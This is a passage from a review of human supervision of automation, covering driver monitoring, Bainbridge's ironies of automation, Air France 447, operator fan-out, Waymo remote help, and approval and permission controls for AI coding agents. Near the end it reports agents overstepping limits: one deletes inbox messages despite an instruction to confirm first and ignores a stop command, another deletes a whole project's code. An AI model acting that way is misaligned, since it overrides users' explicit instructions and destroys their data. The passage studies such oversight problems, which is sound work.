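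UNECE acknowledges that the monitoring detects only physical signs and can't tell whether a driver who is facing forward is thinking about the road. The monitoring also can't detect when a driver is wrong about which mode the car is in. To address such mistakes, the regulation relies on the display, free explanatory material and a ban on describing a system in ways that mislead customers about its level of automation. UNECE also concedes that no regulation can guarantee that drivers read and understand the material.

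The rules on keeping hands on the wheel have since loosened. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, records an amendment that lets approved systems skip the hands-on requests and start manoeuvres themselves. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that, during later talks on further changes, Norway welcomed better driver monitoring but warned that these freedoms could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The objection is strong because a request to hold the wheel, though irritating, is an unmistakable reminder that the car is at Level 2, and without it the driver has to rely more on icons and names.

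In June 2026 the UN forum amended Regulation 171 again and adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes the rules as common safety requirements and a shared way to test whether systems meet them. The FIA, the international motoring federation, responded in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that drivers must understand the difference between systems that help them drive and systems that drive for them. As both kinds spread, more people will own a car with one and borrow or rent a car with the other.

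## Monitoring automation and taking over from it

A driver who knows which mode a car is in may still miss a hazard or respond to it badly. The same is true of anyone who supervises a machine that nearly always works. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation that automation leaves people with the rare, difficult cases and takes away the practice and current knowledge they need to handle them.

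### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants. Designers often automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable. But they can automate only what they know how to specify, so the operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks, including handling faults that nobody foresaw.

Automation removes the routine work that kept operators in practice. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level by hand with few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly, while beginners repeatedly overshoot and correct. Bainbridge argued that a skilled operator who has only monitored the process for a long time may become a beginner again. In an emergency, that operator may be unable to tell whether the output is swinging because the plant is faulty or because the last correction was too large.

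Knowledge also fades without use. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of monitors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Some manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over within seconds has no time to do this.

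Bainbridge built her argument from other people's studies and did not test it as a whole. The argument implies that the most reliable automation may need the largest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice at work.

### Four separate problems

Researchers often describe an operator in this position as "out of the loop". The phrase covers several problems that develop at different speeds and need different remedies:

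| Problem | What goes wrong | When it develops | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of vigilance | Attention drifts from a display on which little happens | Within about half an hour | An alarm |
| Over-reliance | The operator checks the machine too little, given what a failure would cost | After a long run without failures | Practice with the machine's failures |
| Loss of situation awareness | The operator no longer knows the current state or where it is heading | Whenever the operator stops following the process | A good display, and time to study it |
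| Loss of skill | The operator knows what to do but does it badly | Over long periods without practice | Regular manual control or simulator sessions |

The half-hour figure is Bainbridge's summary of laboratory work on vigilance. It applies to displays on which very little happens, so it may be too pessimistic for a driver in busy traffic. She concluded that alarms have to detect rare faults, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

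Even an attentive operator may see little sign of a developing fault, because a good controller compensates for it. Bainbridge therefore wanted automation to fail obviously rather than gradually.

Over-reliance is harder to identify because it is often sensible to check a reliable machine less. A crew that watched only the autopilot would neglect the weather and the radio. Results from driving are also inconsistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some studies found many more glances away from the road when partial automation was on. Some found a less suitable level of mental workload than in manual driving, and others found about the same level.

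### More automation, worse recovery?

If Bainbridge was right, people should recover worse from a failure when the automation was doing more of the work. Onnasch's team tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They call the expected pattern the lumberjack effect, because "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall".

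Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree if it did more of a given function, or if it also took over later functions in the sequence that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens described, which runs from acquiring information to carrying out actions. The meta-analysis ranked the systems within each experiment by degree of automation and by score, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that every increase in automation came with a higher score, and −1 means that every increase came with a lower one.

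| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Manual performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on a second task while it works | 8 | 0.29 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation clearly helps in normal operation. The harm after a failure is less certain but statistically significant (p = 0.03). The results for workload and situation awareness are borderline and varied between experiments. Of the 11 experiments that measured situation awareness, two showed an improvement with more automation and four showed no effect.

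These correlations show how consistent an effect was, not how large. An experiment comparing three systems scored 0.82 if the most automated system was significantly better than the other two and those two did not differ from each other, whether the gain was one second or one minute.

The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments where the more automated system chose actions and the less automated one only analysed information. The correlation with manual performance after a failure was −0.90, which suggests that people who may have to take over should keep making at least some of the decisions. But only two of the six experiments seem to have measured recovery, so the figure only weakly supports a general design rule.

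The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, and most of the tasks were far simpler than running a plant. The meta-analysis is good evidence that the trade-off exists in the laboratory, but it leaves open whether the trade-off holds for professionals.

### Later tests

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students performed a simulated air traffic control task. Half used a system that highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude and left the students to judge whether the aircraft would come too close. The other half used a system that automatically prevented these conflicts by making one aircraft climb. Both systems missed the same six of 30 conflicts.

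Students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the conflicts it missed. They did not miss significantly more of these conflicts themselves, and their workload was not significantly lower. The study therefore supports part of the lumberjack effect. Six failures in 90 minutes is a very high rate for an autopilot, so the students had more reason to stay alert than most pilots do.

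After a student's trust in the automation rose above that student's own average, the student was unexpectedly more likely to catch the next conflict the automation missed. An earlier study by Griffiths's team had found that rising trust slowed people down. One explanation for the new result is that these students trusted the system more because they had learned when it would work, but the experiment can't confirm this. The result suggests that simply making people trust a machine less may not improve their monitoring.

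The main challenge to the lumberjack effect comes from research on expert operators. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear crews in a full simulator. More automation increased the crews' situation awareness and did not measurably harm their handling of failures. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model has "little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

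Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested something else. The automation helped crews carry out procedures, and it kept working throughout. What failed was a valve in the plant. Learning how drivers cope with a flat tyre while their satellite navigation works tells us little about how they cope when the navigation fails. The reply also points out that:

- the experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure;
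- its test of situation awareness asked which plant variables were important, not what their values were;
- there were only eight crews in each condition, which may be too few to detect a real difference;
- the crews' own ratings of being out of the loop did follow the lumberjack pattern.

The first objection, about what failed, is the most serious. It is correct, even though three of the four researchers who wrote the reply had worked on the meta-analysis and were defending their own result. The researchers accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces. Other evidence from such settings is more favourable to automation. In a complex control task studied by Balfe et al. in *Impact of Automation*, operators reported less workload as automation increased, even during disruptions, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation.

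### The four steps of a takeover

A person has to do four things in a takeover, although researchers usually study recovery from failure as a single event. Suppose a Level 3 car travelling at 70 mph issues a takeover request because a broken-down truck is blocking the lane. The driver has to notice the request, understand that the truck is stationary, choose between braking and changing lanes, and carry out the choice without losing control.

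The steps of taking over can overlap, and drivers often move their hands first. A driver may grip the wheel 1.5 seconds after the request and need another 4 seconds to find the truck and check the next lane. The car would travel about 47 metres before the driver touched the wheel and another 125 before they knew what to do. Measuring takeover time only up to the first touch would make this response look quick.

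The driver in the San Antonio crash had responded quickly to earlier alerts but did not react to the stopped car, which shows that response time to alerts can be a poor guide to whether a driver will react to a hazard.

A slower takeover can be better. A driver with plenty of warning may check the mirrors before touching anything, while a driver who has just looked up at a truck has to swerve immediately. Comparisons of takeover times should therefore account for the urgency, what the driver was doing beforehand, and what the driver did next, such as whether they checked the lane they moved into.

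### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying over the Atlantic at night, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors, and their readings disagreed. The autopilot and autothrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The crew had to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings at cruising altitude, where pilots rarely fly manually.

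The pilot flying announced within about two seconds that he had the controls. Holding the existing pitch and thrust would have kept the aircraft close to its normal speed until the sensors recovered, which took about a minute. Instead, he pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, slowed and stalled, and he kept pulling back for most of the descent. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

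| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Notice | The crew knew immediately that the autopilot had disconnected |
| Understand | They did not recognize that the aircraft had stalled |
| Choose | The pilot flying raised the nose, when recovery required lowering it |
| Act | He took the controls almost at once, but made large, abrupt movements |

The display and warnings made the situation harder to understand. A stall warning sounded repeatedly, but it stopped when the measured airspeed became too low for the computers to accept as valid. When the pilot lowered the nose, the speed reading became valid again and the warning returned, so the correct action seemed to trigger it.

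*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* cites this accident and Three Mile Island as signs that operators may be unable to understand a situation and regain control when automation fails. That reading is fair, but one crash can't show how much lack of practice, misleading displays and the shock of the event each contributed. The autopilot failed obviously, as Bainbridge recommended automation should, but this only ensured that the pilots noticed the failure.

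### Showing the automation's reasons and confidence

A display could prepare the operator by showing what the automation is doing, why, what it predicts will happen, and its level of confidence. Researchers call this transparency. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments comparing more and less transparent displays.

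Of the nine experiments that measured situation awareness, some found an improvement, others found no effect, and none found a decline. When the automation proposed a plan, people given its reasons were generally better at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones. Decisions were faster in some experiments and slower in others.

Only two experiments found that more information increased workload. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the display. In the other, the increase was mainly in reported physical effort, which the researchers attributed to extra reading. The remaining results showed no change in workload or a reduction, perhaps because operators no longer had to work out what the automation was doing.

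Three experiments with licensed nuclear operators suggest that the design of a display matters as much as the amount of information it gives. In the first two, displays and messages showed what individual automatic controllers were doing. With these, operators found the work less complex and detected more problems in the plant. In the third, an automatic agent started up the whole plant, and operators who had separate screens showing its activities detected fewer problems than operators without them. The screens may have drawn operators' attention away from the plant.

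Overall, the review supports transparency for people who judge proposals or supervise a machine. But 12 of the 17 experiments used participants without expertise in the task, and some had very small samples. Transparency helps most with understanding, and a clear explanation of a stall would not give a pilot practice at recovering from one.

### Keeping the operator active

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train in a simulator if that is impractical. Some operators apparently wanted more control than they had. At one plant she knew of, operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

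Designers can also leave people a permanent share of the task. In one experiment (*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, 2014), a computer found and identified targets. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when they decided whether to release the weapon than when the computer did everything. This fits the meta-analysis, in which recovery seemed to worsen most once the automation chose the actions.

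The person's share of the task has to be real work. Asking someone to approve every step can cause approval fatigue, which now affects people who supervise AI agents. Extra checking can also make results worse. Bainbridge describes a study in which operators with a computer aid still made the decisions themselves and had the added work of checking the computer.

Controlling a system manually doesn't make operators aware of everything in it. Bainbridge noted that manual operators notice changes in the variables they use for control but may miss changes in others. And if a person does a job less accurately than a machine, keeping them in it makes the everyday work less accurate, while the benefit comes only when the machine fails.

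### Monitoring the operator's attention

When people can't reliably supervise an automated system, the system can monitor their attention. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, compared Level 2 systems from seven carmakers in about 2017. Most inferred the driver's attention from the steering wheel or the car's position in its lane. Only General Motors used a camera facing the driver, and Infiniti's system appeared not to react to an inattentive driver. Tesla's system gave a series of warnings. About 30 seconds after the first, it began slowing the car and disabled automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

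Wheel sensors and cameras can't detect mind wandering. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* compares its effect on drivers with its effect on readers, who understand less of the text in front of them when their minds wander. Attention monitoring therefore can't establish that a driver is ready to take over.

### Reaching a safe state without the operator

The remaining option is to avoid depending on a takeover. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. If a failure develops over several minutes, an operator may have time to work out what is happening, but a failure that develops within seconds requires an automatic response. She argued that if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

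In intermediate situations, operators can sometimes gain time with a response they have practised until it is automatic, such as setting a known pitch and thrust when the airspeed is unreliable. This requires frequent practice in a realistic simulator, and designers have to know the possible failures well enough to cover them all.

Software agents may leave operators less time to take over. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that when agents delegate work to one another, less time passes between a failure and its consequences. They conclude that an operator's presence alone is not oversight, though they did not test this with operators.

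Researchers have written much more about helping supervisors than about doing without them. When Cabrall and colleagues sorted the recommendations in influential studies, about 70% or more of the studies addressed the supervisor's mental processes or surroundings, and fewer than about 5% suggested avoiding the supervisory role. This may partly reflect what researchers choose to study, but some machines also have no simple safe state. An aircraft over the Atlantic has to keep flying, and even a car, which can usually stop, is in danger if it stops in a motorway lane.

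## One supervisor and many machines

A person supervising several machines can attend to only one at a time, at least when the problem takes some thought. While a drone operator plots a new route for one aircraft, the others have to fly unattended. The number of machines one person can handle depends on how long each can run unattended and how much attention it then needs.

### Estimating fan-out

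Neglect time (NT) is how long a person can ignore a machine before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person takes to bring the performance back up, including working out what is wrong. Fan-out (FO) is the number of machines one person can supervise at once without loss of performance. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the usual estimate:

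FO = NT/IT + 1

If a drone can fly for 60 seconds on its own and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one operator can supervise an estimated 60/15 + 1 = 5 drones. While one drone flies alone, the operator has time to deal with four others.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, had reached the same formula from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, which is IT/(IT + NT). Here that is 15/75, or one fifth, so five drones take up all of the operator's time. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead divided activity time (how long a robot keeps making progress after a command) by interaction time. If a drone does useful work while the operator is dealing with it, its activity time is 75 seconds and the answer is still five. If it only hovers during those 15 seconds, its activity time is 60 seconds and the answer is four, because one of the five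 drones is always idle.

The estimate assumes that the machines are identical and independent, that they need help one after another, and that the operator notices each problem immediately. It also leaves no slack, since an operator with five drones is busy every second. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, an operator could manage three drones (busy 60% of the time) but not four (80%).

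### Waiting for attention

Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time (WT) to the formula:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each drone also waits 15 seconds for attention, the estimate falls from five to 60/30 + 1 = 3. The formula counts waiting as operator time, which is reasonable when the operator is idle because they haven't noticed a problem. It is less so when drones are queuing, because the operator is then working on another drone and the formula already counts that work. The estimate may therefore be too low when drones queue. Cummings and Mitchell meant it as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many drones someone will manage.

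In a simulation that measured these waits, 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four drones attacking air defences. Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting, an average of 264 seconds compared with 35 seconds for queues. Including the waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36–67%, depending on the software that helped the operator plan. The estimate fell by 36% even when the drones armed and fired automatically unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

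One version of the software warned of busy periods ahead and suggested how to avoid them. People using it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so this is weak evidence against that design, but it shows how a planning aid can draw attention away from the machines.

An operator's average workload can hide such waits. Suppose that three drones each need 15 seconds of help in a 75-second period:

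| | Drone 1 waits | Drone 2 waits | Drone 3 waits | Operator is busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests 25 seconds apart | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s | 60% of the time |
| All requests at once | 0 s | 15 s | 30 s | 60% of the time |

If the third drone is 20 seconds from a restricted area when it sends a help request, it will enter the area before the operator gets to it. The operator's workload is the same in both rows. Requests also coincide more often than they would by chance, because a storm or a lost satellite signal can affect every drone in the area.

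### An experiment with eighteen robots

Olsen and Wood gave people 18 simulated robots to search a maze for ten targets. They measured fan-out as the average number of robots making progress. Participants raced each other in groups of eight for prize money, because earlier volunteers had not tried very hard. The simplest robots stopped at any obstacle, others bounced off, and the most capable planned a path around obstacles they could sense.

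| Robot | Fan-out, many obstacles | Fan-out, fewer obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a path | 5.11 | 9.09 |

The researchers then varied the speed of the robots. The table shows the results for robots that bounced off obstacles. Effort per robot is activity time divided by fan-out. The last column, speed multiplied by the number of active robots, estimates how much ground they covered together.

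| Speed | Fan-out | Effort per robot | Ground covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.44 | 3.51 | 13.3 |
| 6 | 3.11 | 3.10 | 18.7 |
| 9 | 1.97 | 2.94 | 17.7 |
| 12 | 1.82 | 2.51 | 21.8 |
| 15 | 1.62 | 2.53 | 24.3 |

Each robot took about 39% more effort when 4.44 were active than when 1.62 were. Olsen and Wood attribute this to the extra time a person with more robots spends choosing which to help and remembering what each was doing. If so, interaction time grows with the group, and the simple formula overestimates how many robots one person can handle when the group is large. But the effort figure comes from a calculation rather than participants' ratings of their workload, and the robots' speed changed along with the number active.

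The slowest robots had the highest fan-out, because a slow robot takes longer to reach an obstacle and a person can ignore it for longer. They also covered the least ground, so a high fan-out is a poor goal by itself.

The limit also varies greatly with the task. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a US Army review (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), describes a study in which people could redirect up to 16 missiles before their performance declined. It adds that, in many cases, people could supervise fewer vehicles when each needed more manual work.

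### Directing a group

The fan-out formula applies to someone who attends to machines one at a time. A person can also steer one machine that the others follow, or give the whole group a goal and a boundary. For six robots searching a field, the choices look like this:

| Method | What the person decides | Effort as the group grows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | Where each robot goes next | Rises with every robot | Robots wait for attention |
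| Steering a leader | The leader's path | Nearly constant | Followers can't go where they are needed separately |
| Goal and boundary | The area to search and where not to go | Nearly constant | The person may not know which robot will do what |

The positions of six robots on flat ground have 12 dimensions, and a joystick that steers the leader controls two of them. The rules for following determine the other ten, as they did for the four drones in the display example. If a 10-metre-wide formation comes to a 4-metre gate, the leader can get through but the outer robots can't, unless their program lets them change formation.

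Given a goal and a boundary, the robots can split up and go through the gate in turn. The person no longer controls which robot searches where, and a badly drawn boundary misdirects all six. A robot that breaks down still needs individual attention under either group method, so some of the queue remains.

Some evidence suggests that delegating to a group helps. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Stubbs and others in which a robot "proxy" helped people make plans and supervised less capable robots for them. People with the proxy explored more efficiently and had more accurate mental models of what the robots could do. But Olsen and Wood complained in 2004 that nobody had carefully measured how much effort the various group-control schemes saved.

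The displays would have to change too. For *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 experts on unmanned vehicles and concluded that future supervisors will need to monitor a mission's goals and progress, whereas current displays show vehicles and sensors. They also noted that attempts to give each operator more aircraft, including one with the Predator drone, had limited success.

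### Remote help for driverless taxis

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, uses people to help its taxis one at a time. The car drives itself and requests help when its software is uncertain. In Blaze Media's *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its driverless taxis* (2026), a spokesperson said the remote agents generally answer multiple-choice questions from the car. A question might be whether a lane is closed. The car can reject the answer, and it keeps using its own information while it waits, according to a Waymo post quoted in NDTV's *Waymo Reveals Its Driverless Cars Are "Guided" By Remote Workers In Philippines*.

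*Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (The Star, 2026) reports that only a US-based team that responds to crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car. Waymo says its staff have never done this on US roads, according to Interaksyon's report of the same name (2026).

The staffing and delay figures come from the company itself. Waymo (2026) reported a fleet of 3,000 cars in February, with about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time. That is about 43 cars per agent, though some of the cars will be parked and the 70 include the incident team. The Verge reports delays of about 150 milliseconds for US centres and 250 for those abroad. Particle.news' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive* specifies that these are median one-way delays. At 30 mph, a car travels over 3 metres in 250 milliseconds. That delay would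 matter far more to someone steering the car than to someone telling a stopped car whether a lane is closed.

In February 2026, Senator Markey's office sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox. None disclosed how often remote staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Without that figure, which is closely related to neglect time, nobody outside the companies can judge whether 43 cars per agent is too many. If each of 3,000 cars needed 30 seconds of help once an hour, an average of 25 agents would be busy at any time. If each needed it every ten minutes, the average would be 150, more than twice as many agents as Waymo has on duty.

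Even the lower rate could cause long waits. Suppose a power cut leaves 700 cars needing help at once. If all 70 agents stopped all other work and spent 30 seconds on each car, the last cars would wait four and a half minutes. Yet average workload over the hour would rise only from 36% to 44%. Companies should therefore plan for the worst few minutes as well as the average hour. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, reports that malfunctions during power outages and traffic jams on July 4 have brought public scrutiny of self-driving cars, though this isn't evidence of a queue for remote help.

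Waymo's agents don't passively watch live video, according to Particle.news, so they avoid the problem that caused most of the waiting in the drone experiment. But the car has to detect when it needs help, and it won't request help if it misjudges a situation with high confidence.

The companies also told Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office replied that an NTSB investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. This matters because having people advise the car rather than drive it protects passengers only if the car can recognize bad advice.

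### Running several coding agents

Software developers now supervise groups of AI agents in a similar way. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers from their own research organization at Microsoft. Eight of them usually ran three coding sessions at once, often starting one while they waited for another. They sometimes found that an agent had stopped to ask a question and had been waiting ever since.

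Coding agents may also break the assumption that the machines are independent. If two agents edit the same file, the developer may spend more time reconciling their changes than parallel work saved. Long and colleagues therefore built ParallelPilot, which has three parts:

- A planner identifies tasks that would change the same file or that need another task's result, and proposes an order.
- A logger saves each session in full, along with a medium-length summary and a short one.
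- A dashboard shows a card for each task, which is blue while the agent works, blinks yellow when it needs attention and turns green when it reports that it has finished.

The developer still answers questions in the agent's own window. Sixteen developers, nearly all fairly new to running agents in parallel, worked on two small apps, one with ParallelPilot and one without. They had 20 minutes per app for six tickets, each describing a feature or repair.

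| Average per participant, except where stated | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Participants who finished all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

Participants also reported that keeping track of the agents took less effort. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. They were willing to supervise more agents without feeling better able to correct them, which could be risky on longer projects.

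The gain in speed is large, but the study can't show how much came from the planner rather than the dashboard. Participants also watched a five-minute video on supervising parallel work before using ParallelPilot. They didn't have to review code or merge changes, which can take up much of a developer's interaction time.

Suppose an agent works alone for ten minutes and the developer needs five to check the result and assign the next task. The estimated fan-out is 10/5 + 1 = 3, and the developer finishes 12 tasks an hour. If a new model does the same work in five minutes, fan-out falls to two, but the developer still finishes 12 tasks an hour because each one still takes five minutes of the developer's time. A dashboard that reduces missed questions saves waiting time, but once the developer is checking work continuously, only quicker checking will increase output.

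Long and colleagues also describe DoubleAgents, which helps people organize events and shows the progress of several agents working in parallel. In three one-week deployments, its support for monitoring made reviewing easier and saved time, even for experts. The paper describes another deployment, of three research agents over six weeks, in which users couldn't manage the amount of information, so the researchers sorted the agents' records into categories.

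## Instructing AI agents and approving their actions

A pilot chooses from a fixed set of modes and targets, but a person can ask an AI agent for anything they can put into words, and the agent works out the steps. Zhong, Liao and colleagues point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) that a coding agent may carry out hundreds of file operations and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) with the same access to the computer as its user.

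### The available controls

| Control | What the person does | When it acts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Describes the task and its limits | Throughout the run | The agent misreads, ignores or loses them |
| Agreed plan | Accepts or changes the steps the agent proposes | Before the work starts | The agent departs from the plan |
| Permission mode | Chooses which actions need no approval | Throughout the run | The mode is too loose or too strict for the task |
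| Approval prompt | Allows or refuses one action | Just before the action | The person approves without understanding it |
| Interruption | Stops the agent, and perhaps takes over | During the work | Some of the damage has already happened |
| Undo | Restores an earlier state | Afterwards | Some effects are permanent |

Instructions and plans are text that the model reads but might not follow. The software around the model enforces permission modes and approval prompts, so they can stop an action that the model has already chosen. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

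An agent that stops immediately on command can leave a task half done, such as a folder in which only 100 of 200 files have been renamed. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and noted that a stop button's value depends on what happens to actions in progress. The agent could abandon the current step, finish it or reverse it.

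### From a request to a changed file

Zhong and colleagues give an example in which a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace "hello" with "replaced" in a file called foo, one folder above the project. Codex wrote a shell script and asked for permission to run it. The script contained several decisions that the user had not made:

| What the script does | Did the user ask for it? |
|---|---|
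| Checks that foo exists, and stops with an error if it doesn't | No |
| Replaces "hello" with "replaced" | Yes |
| Makes the change everywhere in the file, including inside longer words | Not specified |
| Overwrites the original without keeping a backup | Not specified |
| Searches the file for both words afterwards and prints the matching lines | No |

The file contained "hello" on one line and "world" on the next, so the script produced what the user wanted. In another file, it would have turned "Othello" into "Otreplaced" and left "Hello" alone because of its capital letter.

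The approval prompt also had an option to allow `sed -i`, the command that edits a file in place, without asking again. A user who chose this option when approving a one-word change would also have approved every later edit the agent made with that command.

By default, Codex's built-in editing tool blocks changes to files outside the project. That rule doesn't cover shell commands, so here the same change needed only the user's approval.

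### What an instruction leaves open

An instruction can pick out one word in one file among millions, but most instructions describe a result that many different actions could produce. If a folder contains ten files, there are 1,024 possible sets of files to delete, including none and all of them. "Delete the old ones" doesn't specify which set the user means. Ten yes-or-no answers would identify the set, but the user would have to look at every file, which is the work they wanted to avoid.

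People often delegate to each other in vague language. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that this works because a colleague has absorbed the organization's habits and can explain how they understood the request. An AI agent lacks this professional background, and a conversation with it may not reliably correct its behaviour. They conclude that users must state the reasons behind a task explicitly and in advance.

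Longer instructions help only if the agent follows them. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had a flaw that could let them do so. In 130 of the reports, the model did something the user didn't intend. One agent, asked to find a file in the project, searched the user's entire home directory. Another was asked to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code.

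The second agent's instruction was clear. In 56 reports the agent failed to follow an explicit instruction, and in 28 of these the software had removed the instruction from the model's working text while shortening a long session. Neither better wording nor a model better at following instructions could have prevented those 28 failures, because the model no longer had the instruction.

### Controls with a single number

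Some controls on a model resemble an altitude selector more than a sentence. A reasoning-effort setting determines roughly how much a model works through a problem before it answers. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's internal activity:

h′ = h + αv

Here *h* is the list of numbers representing the model's activity at one layer, *v* is the direction and α is the strength. To find a direction for flattery, researchers can subtract the model's average activity during plain answers from its average activity during flattering ones. A positive α then makes the model more flattering, and a negative α makes it less flattering.

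Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, tested steering on two small open models. They trained the models on data that made them malicious, flattering or prone to inventing facts, then subtracted the matching vector while the models answered questions. This weakened the unwanted trait, but stronger steering also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Adding the vector during training, so that the models had less need to learn the trait, preserved more of their general ability. Because the models were only answering questions, the experiment doesn't show how steering would affect an agent's choice of commands.

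Unlike the altitude selector, which gives the autopilot a target to hold, α in simple steering sets only the size of a push. No feedback loop checks how flattering the model has become or detects side effects like this one. Someone has to find a suitable strength by trial, and they need access to the model's internal activity, which users of commercial agents generally don't have.

Changing one number can make an agent more thorough or less flattering in everything it does, but a user can't use that number to specify which file to edit. These settings can therefore only supplement written instructions.

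### Permission modes

An agent's permission mode determines which actions it may take without asking. The defaults differ widely. Zhong and colleagues compared what six coding agents did when their built-in tools tried to change a file:

| Agent | File inside the project | File outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask | Ask |
| Codex | Allow | Refuse |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask |
| Gemini CLI | Ask | Refuse |
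| Cursor | Allow | Allow |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask | Refuse |

A developer who moves from Claude Code to Cursor could wait for an approval prompt that doesn't appear. This would be mode confusion, much like a driver's in an unfamiliar rental car. Comparing the tools' defaults doesn't show how often it happens.

The default for approving actions in Claude Code has also changed. It originally asked users before running commands or changing files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. In this mode, a program called a classifier checks each action in place of the user and sorts it as safe or risky. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems.

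Auto mode has some of the features that caused trouble on the flight deck. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. This is an indirect mode change, though the next approval prompt makes the change obvious.

Many users have created rules that let the agent run any Python command without asking, which in practice allows it to do almost anything. Auto mode suspends these rules, but they apply again as soon as the user leaves it. A user with such a rule who switches from auto mode to manual approval to be more careful may not realize that Python commands now run without any check.

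### How people answer approval prompts

User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports in Zhong and colleagues' study. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, including a few of those 80, the approval prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but the user is approving whatever code that file contains.

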